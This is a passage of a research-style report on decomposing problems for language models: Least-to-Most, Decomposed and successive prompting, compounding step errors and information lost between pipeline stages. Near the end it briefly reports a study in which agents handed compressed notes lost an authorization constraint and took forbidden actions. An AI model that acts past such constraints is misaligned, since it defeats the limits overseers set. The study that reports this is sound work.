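|---|---|---|---|
| When the model writes a sub-question | All at the start | After the previous answer | After the previous answer |
| What answers it | One model with one solving prompt | One model with exemplars chosen for that sub-question, or a calculator | A handler for that kind of sub-query |
| What the answering call receives | The facts and all earlier questions and answers | The passage and the current sub-question | The sub-query, with a passage if the task has one |

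Successive prompting relies mainly on one general question-answerer, as Least-to-Most prompting does, but it chooses each question only after the previous one has been answered, as Decomposed Prompting does. Dua and colleagues argued that this helps with questions that need a long chain of references.

Successive prompting was tested on DROP with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The results were measured in F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. With the best set of exemplars for each method, standard prompting scored 24.9, chain-of-thought prompting 27.6 and successive prompting 31.9. Without the calculator, successive prompting scored 29.9, so the calculator accounts for almost half of its lead over chain-of-thought prompting. The rest could come from alternating between asking and answering simpler questions or from choosing new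 exemplars at each step, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Dua and colleagues also trained separate models to write the questions and answer them. Prompting alone scored 30.8. Training only the question-writer raised the score to 31.4, training only the answerer raised it to 40.3, and training both raised it to 51.3. Training the question-writer helped much more when the answerer was trained too.

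### Planning in advance or one step at a time

It is still an open question whether AI agents, models that act through tools such as databases and search engines, should make a complete plan first or extend the plan after each answer. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls these approaches proactive and progressive decomposition, and classifies Least-to-Most prompting as proactive. Its main example of progressive decomposition is ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions within one prompt.

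Writing a complete plan first takes less computation because the model does not have to reread everything before each step, but the plan relies on guesses about answers that are not yet available. Another survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that planning first is still the default for tool use and code generation when the possible actions are well specified.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model for a whole plan with asking it for one action at a time. It tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or documents, with almost identical prompts for the two approaches. Steps in a plan could refer to an earlier step's output by number, as #1 does in Decomposed Prompting, so they could use results that did not exist when the model wrote the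 plan. If a step failed, the model saw what had happened so far and planned the rest again.

Neither planning everything first nor planning step by step was consistently more accurate. Step-by-step planning scored almost 10 points higher for Qwen3-235B on combined HotpotQA questions, but about 15 points lower for Gemini-3-Flash on GrailQA, a database benchmark. Planning everything first generally used a third to a half as many tokens. Both approaches did worse on questions with longer chains of steps or more parallel branches.

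Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call on 29.3% of GrailQA questions when it planned one step at a time, compared with 1.9% when it planned everything first. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a whole new plan pushes a model to change its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easy to try the same thing again.

They also suggest that planning up front is considered brittle partly because earlier comparisons gave it no way to recover from a failed step. Least-to-Most prompting can't recover either, since its list of subproblems stays fixed whatever the answers are. Decomposed Prompting could in principle change course after any answer. But replanning in the experiment started only when a tool returned no valid result, so a plausible wrong answer would not have triggered it.

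The questions in this study were well defined, and their data sources did not change. Otani and colleagues expect planning one step at a time to keep its advantage in exploratory tasks, where an agent has to find out what a database contains before it can know what to ask.

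## How an error in one step reaches the final answer

Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting both pass answers from one call to the next without checking them, so the next call treats a plausible wrong answer like a right one. An error can start in three places. The decomposer can write a bad list of subproblems, as when the café list leaves out the lattes. A solving call can get a subproblem wrong, as when it calculates $5 for the cappuccinos. The model can also combine or copy correct partial answers wrongly, for example by adding $6, $6, $3 and $2 and writing $16.

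### Where the errors started

Zhou and colleagues read the wrong answers that Least-to-Most prompting produced on three tasks. They used different categories for each task, and the table regroups their counts by where the error started.

| Task | Wrong answers read | Bad split | Wrong answer to a subproblem | Bad joining or copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 12 words | 20 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
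| SCAN, length split | 13 (all of them) | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| DROP | 20 | 4 | 13 | no separate count |

One last-letter answer contained two errors. The other three DROP answers were actually right, and the benchmark's own labels were wrong.

When the model made an error on the last-letter task, it had nearly always found the right letter but attached it incorrectly. It dropped a letter in 12 cases and added one in 7. For "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", it had "dte" from the earlier calls and found the "w", but wrote "dte" again instead of "dtew".

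In 7 of 20 sampled failures on four-word lists, the model used the recursive exemplar for the first two words, where it should have used the base case. Given "upper, unexpectedly, specifically, connection", it began as if "upper" alone had already produced "er", so its first answer was "ery" instead of "ry". The later calls added "y" and "n" correctly but kept the stray "e", so the final answer was "eryyn". This kind of error disappeared from the samples when the prompt had four exemplars, but accuracy on twelve-word lists rose only from 74.0% to 76.6%, because the joining errors remained.

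On SCAN, code-davinci-002 split every command correctly. In 7 of its 13 failures, it translated both halves correctly but joined them in the wrong order, as if "after" meant "and". In the other 6, it miscounted repetitions. "Run around right thrice" needs twelve repetitions (four times three), but in one case the model wrote nine. The older code-davinci-001 made a wider range of mistakes. Of 20 failures, 7 included a bad split and 4 a copying error.

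DROP was the only one of the three tasks where code-davinci-002 sometimes failed to split the question into subproblems. When asked how many cities a French commander laid waste to on his way to Constantinople, it produced a single subproblem, the same question in a different word order. Wrong answers to subproblems were more common, and one example shows how a first mistake reaches the final answer. A passage about the city of Orem says that in the 2000 census 3.64% of residents were of another race and 2.18% were of two or more races. The question is what percentage were *not* of two or more races.

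1. The decomposer sensibly asks what percentage were of two or more races.
2. The solving call adds the two figures, 3.64% + 2.18%, and answers 5.82%. The right answer is 2.18%.
3. The last call subtracts, 100% − 5.82%, and answers 94.18%. The right answer is 97.82%.

The subtraction is correct. The last call still included the passage, so the model could have found 2.18% there, but its exemplars had shown it how to build on earlier answers.

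These are small samples, and all three tasks are fairly easy to split. On GSM8K, where hand-written splits fixed nearly every failure, the decomposer presumably causes a far larger share of the errors.

### Multiplying the success rates

Let p_d be the probability that the decomposer writes a usable list. Let p₁ be the probability that the model then solves the first subproblem, p₂ the probability that it solves the next one after getting the first right, and so on. The probability that everything goes right is

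P = p_d × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Written this way, the formula is always true, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. It becomes a prediction when somebody measures each step separately, multiplies the results, and expects P to equal the accuracy of the final answer. That product rule holds only under three assumptions:

- **Independence.** A step succeeds as often within the sequence as it does alone.
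- **Every step is necessary.** No step on the list is optional.
- **No repair.** Nothing later corrects an earlier error or cancels it out.

If every solving step has the same success rate p, the rule becomes P = p_d × pⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a proof and an upper limit under the same assumptions. If each step fails with probability ε, all N steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).

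Small changes in the accuracy of each step therefore have a large effect on the accuracy of the final answer. With a perfect decomposer, twelve steps at 97% accuracy give a correct final answer 69% of the time, and fifty steps give one 22% of the time. Raising each of the twelve steps to 98% increases final accuracy to 78%, whereas making an imperfect decomposer one point more reliable would add less than one point.

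People often use the rule to explain results without testing it. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways for a model to turn plain questions about a program's code into queries for an analysis tool. An agent that called tools in a loop did worse than a single call that filled in a fixed form (25.0% against 58.3% with the larger Qwen model). Narasimhan attributes the gap to compounding errors, since four tool calls that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed about 66% of the time. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not measure each call's success rate.

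### Testing the rule on last letters

Last-letter concatenation is a good test of the product rule. The decomposer split every list correctly, so p_d is 1, and each extra word adds one solving call. If the rule holds, each added word should multiply accuracy by the same factor.

The predictions below start from the measured accuracy on four-word lists and multiply it by a constant factor for each added word, chosen to match the measured accuracy on twelve-word lists. The factor is about 0.97 for Least-to-Most prompting and about 0.885 for chain-of-thought prompting. These factors were calculated for this report from the published accuracies and do not appear in the paper by Zhou and colleagues.

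| Words | Least-to-Most, measured | Least-to-Most, predicted | Chain of thought, measured | Chain of thought, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 6 | 88.4% | 88.5% | 69.2% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 83.0% | 83.4% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 78.6% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| 12 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 31.8% | 31.8% |

The first and last rows determine the curve, so only the three middle rows test it. The predictions for Least-to-Most prompting are within about two percentage points of the measurements, which is roughly the sampling error for 500 lists. A constant error rate is therefore enough to explain its decline, although five rows are too few to rule out a rate that rises slowly.

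Chain-of-thought prompting had an average accuracy of about 96% per word on four-word lists, but each added word multiplied its accuracy on the whole list by 0.885. With Least-to-Most prompting, each of the three solving calls on a four-word list succeeded about 98% of the time, and each later call about 97%, so the steps became only slightly harder as the lists grew.

The way the prompts are built probably explains some of this. In Least-to-Most prompting, the call that handles the first four words gets the same prompt whether the full list has four words or twelve, so the length of the whole problem can't affect the early steps. A chain-of-thought prompt contains the full list from the start.

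### What repair changes

The product rule predicts that accuracy falls towards zero as steps are added. It does not have to, if later steps sometimes correct earlier mistakes. Suppose that a right running answer stays right with probability p at each step, and that a wrong one becomes right again with probability r. If aₙ is the probability that the running answer is right after n steps, then

aₙ₊₁ = p × aₙ + r × (1 − aₙ)

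After many steps, aₙ approaches r / (1 − p + r), the value that this equation leaves unchanged. With p = 0.97 and r = 0.1, that is about 77%. Accuracy is about 81% after twelve steps, compared with 69% without repair, and about 77% after fifty steps, compared with 22%. If the sequence is long enough, even a small chance of repair improves accuracy more than a slightly better p.

Least-to-Most prompting rarely recovers in this way, though Zhou and colleagues found one case. For the SCAN command "look around right twice after jump around left twice", code-davinci-001 left "jump around left" out of its list but still translated "jump around left twice" correctly. The final answer was still wrong because the model then treated "after" as "and". The last-letter accuracies show no clear sign of levelling off, so r was probably close to zero on that task.

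### Do errors compound this way in newer models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that the simple product rule is too optimistic. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 without tools on tasks that repeat one simple operation. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet. Each letter is a separate problem, so the product rule should work well.

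It did not. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed, at anywhere from 7 to 344 steps depending on the model and task. A constant error rate fitted badly on all 19 curves. Hou and colleagues got a much better fit with a rate per step that grows with the length N of the whole task:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α is how fast it grows. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the product rule. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Even at α = 1.02, the error rate per step in a 100-step task is about seven times the basic rate. Other curves with a sharp drop fitted about as well, so the data show the collapse but not its cause. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so each reply was ten times as long as an answer to one problem of length N. If the collapse depends on the length of a single reply, splitting a long task into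 short calls should avoid much of it.

Success rates can also appear to follow the product rule when the steps are not independent. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) asked models to find paths through mazes where they had to collect keys to open locked doors. Success fell roughly exponentially with path length, as the rule predicts. But the models did worse from the start on longer problems, with an error at, say, the fifth move much more likely in an 80-move problem than in a 20-move one. Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that this may be why splitting long problems often helps, which fits the comparison of the two last-letter prompts.

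Another way to test the rule is to join problems of known difficulty. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) paired grade-school problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, and compared accuracy on the pairs with the product of the accuracies on each problem alone. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) built longer chains of the same kind for Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model that solved 82.79% of the problems when given them one at a time.

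| Problems in the chain | Product rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.54% | 35.06% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 20.07% |
| 4 | 47% | 6.70% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.57% |

As chains grew from one problem to five, each added problem cut accuracy to a little under half its previous value on average. The decline is still roughly geometric, but much steeper than we would expect from the single-problem score. Motwani and colleagues add a factor σ to the rule for the extra skill that chains require, such as keeping track of earlier values. Models can learn some of that skill. Training on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains only to 39.42%, while training on chains that gradually lengthened to five problems raised it to 58.51%.

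Larger reasoning models have the same difficulty, though not on every test. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chained competition problems together and counted a reply as correct only if every answer in it was right. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. If it had solved each problem in a chain independently at its single-problem rate, it would have scored about 51%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the score predicted this way on the 2024 problems, with 69.2% against about 72%, but fell far short on the 2025 ones, with 29.2% against about 67%.

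The 25 models in that study often rechecked their work on the current problem but failed to find mistakes in earlier ones. So r may be reasonably high within a problem but close to zero across problems, and the value across problems is the one that matters for a chain. The models also often stopped after answering only some of the questions.

Evidence from unrelated problems is noisier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, joined 250 pairs of maths questions from different subjects and found that the accuracies of 11 reasoning models did not multiply as the rule predicts. But they estimated each accuracy from only eight attempts, so even a model that followed the rule exactly would have deviated somewhat from it in their results. Models can also do better than the rule predicts. DeepSeek-R1 got a squaring question right 38% of the time and a longer question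 that included the squaring 50% of the time.

### Which steps to count

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors are concentrated on a few tokens that decide the outcome, so accuracy can fall slowly, or stop falling, as the text gets longer. They criticize the common argument that a model with a fixed error rate per token must eventually fail on long outputs.

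*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) uses five well-known papers often cited for steep decay to argue, similarly, that the number of hard decisions matters rather than the length of the text. Multiplying long numbers is the extreme case, because every partial product and carry is a hard decision.

This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. The n in the product rule is the number of steps, and a long but easy explanation adds few steps that can fail. The values of p and n therefore depend on how someone divides the work into steps. That division is obvious in last-letter concatenation, where each word adds one join, but much less clear in a word problem.

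A model can also solve every subproblem and still fail to combine the answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 write a list of intermediate goals for each of 354 maths problems. They tested six models on each goal separately, then on the full problem with increasing help, up to the list of goals and all their correct answers. The models solved every goal separately but never the full problem for 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both goals in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem eight times after receiving both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

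The shares would be lower on ordinary problems. Wang and colleagues chose problems that a base version of Qwen3-8B had failed as a whole but could solve in parts, and a model passed a goal if it succeeded once in eight attempts. They also left out the final step that combines the results, to avoid giving away the answer. So the finding is best read as evidence that combining can be a hard step of its own. The product rule can include it as one more factor:

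P = p_d × p₁ × … × pₙ × p_c

In Least-to-Most prompting, the last call combines the earlier answers, so pₙ already includes p_c. A hard final step can still fail when every earlier answer is correct, as in the seven SCAN failures with "after".

### Losses in a two-stage system

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that measure how much each stage loses. Its method tries to infer what a user wanted from a record of their taps and clicks on a website or phone. First, a small model summarizes each screen and action. Then a fine-tuned model reads all the summaries and writes a sentence stating the user's goal, such as booking a certain flight on a certain day.

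Cohen and colleagues broke the true intents into separate facts and traced them through both stages on Mind2Web, a set of recorded website tasks. The first stage's summaries lost 16% of the facts, and the second stage lost 18% of those that remained, so about 69% reached the final answer (0.84 × 0.82). The second stage also invented 8% of the facts in its answers, and 20% of the rest were wrong or irrelevant details carried over from the summaries.

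The second stage received only summaries, so it could recover a fact missing from them only by guessing. Early versions learned to guess because their training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete intents. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by removing from the training answers anything that the summaries did not contain. Without that fix, the system recovered slightly more of the true facts but added more false ones.

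Even with these losses, the two-stage system beat the same small model working in one call. With two stages, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 0.752 on a measure that counts both missed and wrong facts, against 0.659 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.653 when fine-tuned to do the whole task at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 in one call. Splitting a task can therefore help even when the handoff loses information, if a single call would lose more.

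## What is lost when a stage cannot see the original problem

The final answer can be wrong even when no stage makes a mistake, because a later stage may lack a fact it needs. In the two-stage system of Cohen and colleagues, the second model could only guess at details missing from the summaries. The café problem carries the same risk, because Zhou and colleagues left the lattes out of their list of subproblems. A solver that received only the answers to the listed questions would get Sandy's change wrong even if its arithmetic were correct.

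### What each call receives

Least-to-Most prompting avoids this loss on word problems because every solving prompt includes the text of the problem. The solving exemplar for the café problem doesn't follow the list of subproblems. It goes straight to how much Sandy spent on drinks and works out all four costs from the problem text, including the lattes. A model that imitates this exemplar can fill a gap in the list without anyone noticing the gap.

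The problem text matters even when the list has no gap. In another of the paper's exemplars, three fireflies are dancing, four less than a dozen join them, two fly away, and the problem asks how many remain. The hand-written list has one question, which is how many joined. The answer to that question is 8, but reaching the final answer of 9 also requires the three original fireflies and the two that left, and those numbers are only in the problem.

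In Decomposed Prompting, by contrast, a handler normally gets only its sub-query.

| Call | Original problem in its context | Earlier answers in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-Most, solving a word problem | Yes | All |
| Decomposed Prompting, decomposer | Yes | All |
| Decomposed Prompting, handler | Only what the decomposer puts in the sub-query | Only those that the sub-query includes |

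A handler that sees only its sub-query loses nothing if the sub-query is complete in itself, such as finding the fourth letter of "Herbert". But a handler that received only "How many fireflies joined?" could not answer it. The same question works as a subproblem in Least-to-Most prompting because the model also sees the original problem. Here, the decomposer would have to include the facts in the sub-query, for example by sending "What is four less than a dozen?"

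Khot and colleagues gave some handlers more text. In their maths prompts, the decomposer copies the whole word problem into the sub-query for the handler that does the reasoning. For CommaQA, the handlers also read the passage. Whether a handler lacks a fact therefore depends largely on the decomposer's exemplars.

### Why a message cannot improve on the problem

There is a general argument that passing on a message instead of the problem can only lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write Y for the correct answer, C for the full context and M for a message written from that context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

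I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. The proof that this matters for accuracy is short. Anyone who has C can write M from it and then do whatever the next stage would have done with M. The best possible solver with C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible solver with M. The reverse does not hold, since nobody can work out the price of a latte from "$6, $6 and $2".

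Real models are not the best possible solvers, and they use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela treat this as if the model saw a degraded version of C, with some facts deleted or buried among distractions. The inequality does not determine whether a degraded C is better or worse than a well-written M. The argument therefore guarantees nothing about a particular model, and the amount that model loses has to be measured.

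### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured it for pipelines, which are fixed sequences of calls with one call per stage. They ran each pipeline in versions, or arms, that differ only in what the stages receive:

- **Strict arm.** The first stage reads the problem. Each later stage gets only the previous stage's output.
- **Full arm.** Each later stage gets the previous stage's output and the original problem. Showing a stage the problem again in this way is called re-grounding.

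They define the cost of the missing problem as

decomposition tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

For reference, they also had each model solve the whole problem in a single call with chain-of-thought prompting. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had compared shared and separate contexts in 2023, but their comparison also changed the number of calls. Here both arms use the same model, stages, stage prompts and limit on output length. The prompts in both arms tell the model that it does not have the original problem. This is false in the full arm, which if anything should lower that arm's accuracy and make the accuracy lost by hiding the problem look smaller.

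Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from nine organisations, with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They used 200 problems from each of two maths benchmarks, GSM-Hard (a harder rewrite of GSM8K) and MATH-500 (a selection from MATH). Their main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the problem's quantities and goal, the second writes the expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

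The largest gap between the strict and full arms was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict arm and 55.5% in the full arm, although both arms used the same four calls with the same instructions. In a single call, it solved 79.5%.

Most models lost accuracy, though usually much less than that. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. One other model could not be included because its context was too small for the common output limit. Across the three main pipelines, the average tax was 15.2 points when the first stage condensed the problem into a list and 3.9 points when it restated the problem in prose. With 200 problems, each measurement of the tax is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so small taxes for individual models may be noise.

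Re-grounding did not make splitting worthwhile on these benchmarks. Where a single call beat the strict arm by more than 5 points, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap, but across all 444 comparisons the full arm was still 7 points less accurate than a single call on average. The real difference may be larger, because some models hit the output limit during the single call. When a model can solve the problem in one call, the best way to avoid this loss of accuracy is not to split the problem.

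### Is it the missing problem or the shorter prompt?

The full arm gives a model more text as well as more information, so Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard. They kept the problem's layout but replaced all but at most one of its words with blanks. This added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, but accuracy did not improve on any of the three models (−1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points). The improvement on GSM-Hard therefore came from the problem's content rather than the extra text. They did not run a placebo on MATH-500.

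Showing part of the problem helped surprisingly little. With half the words visible, accuracy barely rose, although Bu and colleagues had predicted at least 30% of the full gain. With three quarters visible, the three models recovered 40%, 31% and 15% of the full gain. This makes sense for word problems, where one missing number usually makes the answer impossible to find. In the café problem, losing just the line about the latte changes the answer.

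The study has no control in which the strict arm uses the extra tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt. Such a control could show that part of the loss can be recovered without the original problem.

### Newer models

Bu and colleagues had planned to change the paper's title if their three newest models no longer lost accuracy, but all three still did. The table shows their results with the four-stage pipeline on MATH-500. Each full-arm figure is the sum of the published strict accuracy and tax.

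| Model | Strict arm | Full arm | Single call | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% | 37.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 22.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 10.0 points |

They lost 23.2 points on average, compared with 33.8 for three older models (gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Better models reduce the loss but don't remove it, as one would expect if the cause is a missing fact. gemma-4-12B, for example, is good at maths but fails more than half the problems when it has to work from another call's notes.

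In the older models, however, the loss in accuracy depended mostly on whether the sending stage was told to condense the problem. For gemma-4-12B, that instruction made a difference of only about 1 point on MATH-500. Allowing the receiving stage to reason step by step, instead of only writing the expressions to compute, made a difference of about 14 points.

### Keeping the relationships

The first repair is to change what a stage passes on. In another problem from the Least-to-Most paper, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. A stage told to list the quantities might write "Elsa: 5 apples. Anna: 2 apples. Find the total." The next stage will then answer 7 instead of 12, because the list keeps both numbers but omits that Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa.

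Bu and colleagues tested this on a three-stage pipeline by changing one stage's instruction. The stage had to keep either the quantities alone or the quantities and "every relationship stated between them", and write either a list or plain prose. The table gives the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

| What the stage must keep | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
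| Quantities only | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

With a list, asking for the relationships cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. It lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard, where the fourth lost only 2 points either way. Writing prose also helped gemma-3-12B a great deal, probably because it is hard to write a sentence about Anna's apples without saying how they relate to Elsa's.

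The phrase "numerical quantities" caused some of the damage. When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage pipeline's prompts without mathematical vocabulary, the accuracy loss from using the condensed list on MATH-500 shrank by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. Many MATH problems depend on a function or a shape, which a stage prompted for numbers may leave out. But the same rewording did not help in a four-stage pipeline, where gemma-3-12B's loss was 45.0 points with the new wording and 35.5 with the old.

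### Where to show the problem again

The second repair is re-grounding, or giving a stage the original problem again. If only one stage can receive it, the earliest is not always the best choice, even though every later stage depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first stage restates the problem faithfully, whose second condenses it, and whose third solves it. Information is lost between the second stage and the third.

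Re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second on all seven models and both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, close to the 25 points gained by re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding the second lowered it by 2.5 points. Re-grounding the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points, and on GSM-Hard for three of the seven. Half a point is one problem in 200, so the evidence that re-grounding the second stage did not help on MATH-500 is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

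Giving the second stage the original problem as well did not get the missing facts to the next stage, probably because the second stage already had a good restatement and its instructions still told it to pass on a condensed version.

When information was lost between the first and second stages, re-grounding either of the two later stages in the original problem helped by about the same amount. Bu and colleagues had predicted that the earlier of the two would benefit more.

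Least-to-Most prompting on word problems already includes this repair, because every solving call starts with the problem text. Decomposed Prompting could do the equivalent by sending the original question to the handler that does most of the reasoning. The program used to find where Lost Gravity was made does something similar, since its final handler gets both the original question and the retrieved paragraphs.

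### A prediction that failed

Bu and colleagues also proposed a rule for predicting which stage loses accuracy. A stage that receives a condensed message should lose accuracy if it is allowed to write only expressions, but not if it is allowed to reason step by step, since it could then work out what was missing. They made their predictions before running two new pipelines on GSM-Hard.

One pipeline had both kinds of stage, and each stage read a condensed list. For each stage, the table shows how much accuracy rose when only that stage received the original problem.

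| Model | Stage that may write only expressions | Stage that may reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 points | 27.0 points |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 points | 46.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 point | 24.5 points |
| phi-4 | 3.0 points | 3.5 points |

This is the opposite of what the rule predicted. Four predictions could distinguish the rule from a simpler one. Three failed and the fourth could not be scored, so Bu and colleagues count the rule as refuted. The failure fits Tran and Kiela's argument, because allowing a stage to reason does not give it a fact missing from its context. Bu and colleagues suggest that the tax may fall mainly on the stage that does the most substantial reasoning. The experiment can't confirm this, because that stage was also the one allowed to reason in this pipeline. They advise re-grounding one stage at a time to see which one benefits.

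The researchers recorded dated predictions, which is why failures like this one are visible. They had originally registered the study to test a different idea, a program that reads a pipeline's prompts and chooses which stages to re-ground, but they never scored the main predictions for that idea and later withdrew them. The evidence for the size of the loss and the direction of the repairs' effects comes from many models, but the more detailed explanation of what causes the loss is less certain.

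### How far the result carries

The strict arm withholds more information than either 2022 method. It removes the original problem and every earlier output except the last one, whereas a Least-to-Most solving call keeps all of these. Decomposed Prompting is closer to the strict arm, but its decomposer still has the question when it writes each sub-query. A stage that gets the problem back can also recompute earlier answers it no longer has, so the tax combines the loss of the problem with the loss of earlier outputs, and the study doesn't separate the two. The 40.5 points are a reason for caution about pipelines that pass a single message from stage to stage, but they don't estimate what Least-to-Most or Decomposed Prompting loses.

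All the pipelines were written by hand, both main benchmarks are mathematical, and no model had more than 24 billion parameters. The only other task with clean results was last-letter concatenation, where the loss was smaller in all four comparisons. With the same kind of pipeline, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on last letters. This is weak evidence because only two models gave usable pairs of results, but a smaller loss is plausible because a list of words is easy to pass on in full.

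Facts can also get lost between stages outside maths. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes tests in which one AI agent recognises a constraint, such as a missing authorization, and hands the task to another. When the second agent received the recorded state directly, every constraint survived and the agent took no forbidden actions. When the information passed through several rounds of compression, the constraint lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and a forbidden action followed in 31.9%. Sometimes the text still mentioned the constraint but presented it as an optional check, much as the number of Anna's apples was passed on without its meaning.

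### When a fresh context is worth the loss

Showing every stage everything is not always the answer, because a long context causes errors of its own. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, set the two costs against each other. If a step fails with probability ε, they give it a cost of −ln(1 − ε), so that costs add up across steps. Suppose that this cost rises by λ for each token of context, that each step adds k tokens, and that a handoff needs a note of s tokens and has a cost of h. A fresh call for each step then beats one growing context once the number of steps exceeds

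2(h + λs) / (λk)

With their illustrative values (k = 400, s = 300, h = 0.02 and λ = 0.000005), this is 21.5, so splitting does better from 22 steps onward. If context length did not affect accuracy, λ would be 0 and splitting would never do better, which matches Tran and Kiela's inequality.

Anchan and Sen tested the idea by having gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance on ledgers of transactions. Some transactions cancel an earlier one and identify it only by a code, so the model needs facts from several steps back. One version processed the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note from the previous conversation. The table shows how often each version got the final balance exactly right on 100 ledgers of each length.

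| Transactions | One growing context | Fresh context every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the growing conversation, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The handoffs lost little by comparison, probably because the instructions explicitly required each note to contain the balance, any amounts on hold, and the codes and amounts of the last twelve transactions. In separate tests, the balance came through correctly in at least 99 of 100 handoffs. Specifying what a note must contain is the same remedy as telling a stage to keep the relationships.

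Anchan and Sen measured the two effects separately and predicted from them that splitting would start to do better at about 10 transactions. They tested nothing shorter than 20, so the results confirm that splitting does better on long ledgers but not the length at which it starts to. They also used only one model, at a low reasoning setting, and both versions did badly on the longest ledgers.

The advice in the two studies differs because their problems differ in length. A MATH problem is usually short, so repeating it at every stage adds few tokens and restores whatever an earlier stage left out. A ledger of 100 transactions takes about 40,000 tokens, and repeating it would bring back the long context that caused most of the errors.

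## Problems whose steps branch and merge

Chen and colleagues object to Least-to-Most and Decomposed Prompting in a strong and a weaker form. The strong claim is that the methods only work for problems that break down into a sequence of subproblems, which would rule out long multiplication and dynamic programming, where the answer to a problem is built from the answers to smaller, overlapping versions of it. The weaker claim is that for problems with more general computation graphs, it is "less intuitive, if not possible" to write the exemplars. An example with a list of five numbers is enough to refute the strong claim. The weaker claim is partly right, because somebody has to work out the graph, and for some problems nobody can do that before solving them.

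### Measuring a graph

Both of those examples come from work by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, who used computation graphs to measure how complicated a problem is. Their graphs include the inputs as nodes, so the café problem has 15: four prices, four quantities, the twenty-dollar bill, the four products, the total and the change. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. They defined these measures:

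- Reasoning depth is the largest layer number. The café problem has a depth of 3, with the products in layer 1, the total in layer 2 and the change in layer 3.
- Average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, here 15 / 3 = 5. Adding up a list one number at a time has an average parallelism of about 2, however long the list is.
- Reasoning width is meant to capture how many values a solver has to keep track of at once. The definition takes the most common distance from a node to its nearest input. That gives a distance and not a count, so Dziri and colleagues presumably meant the number of nodes at that distance.

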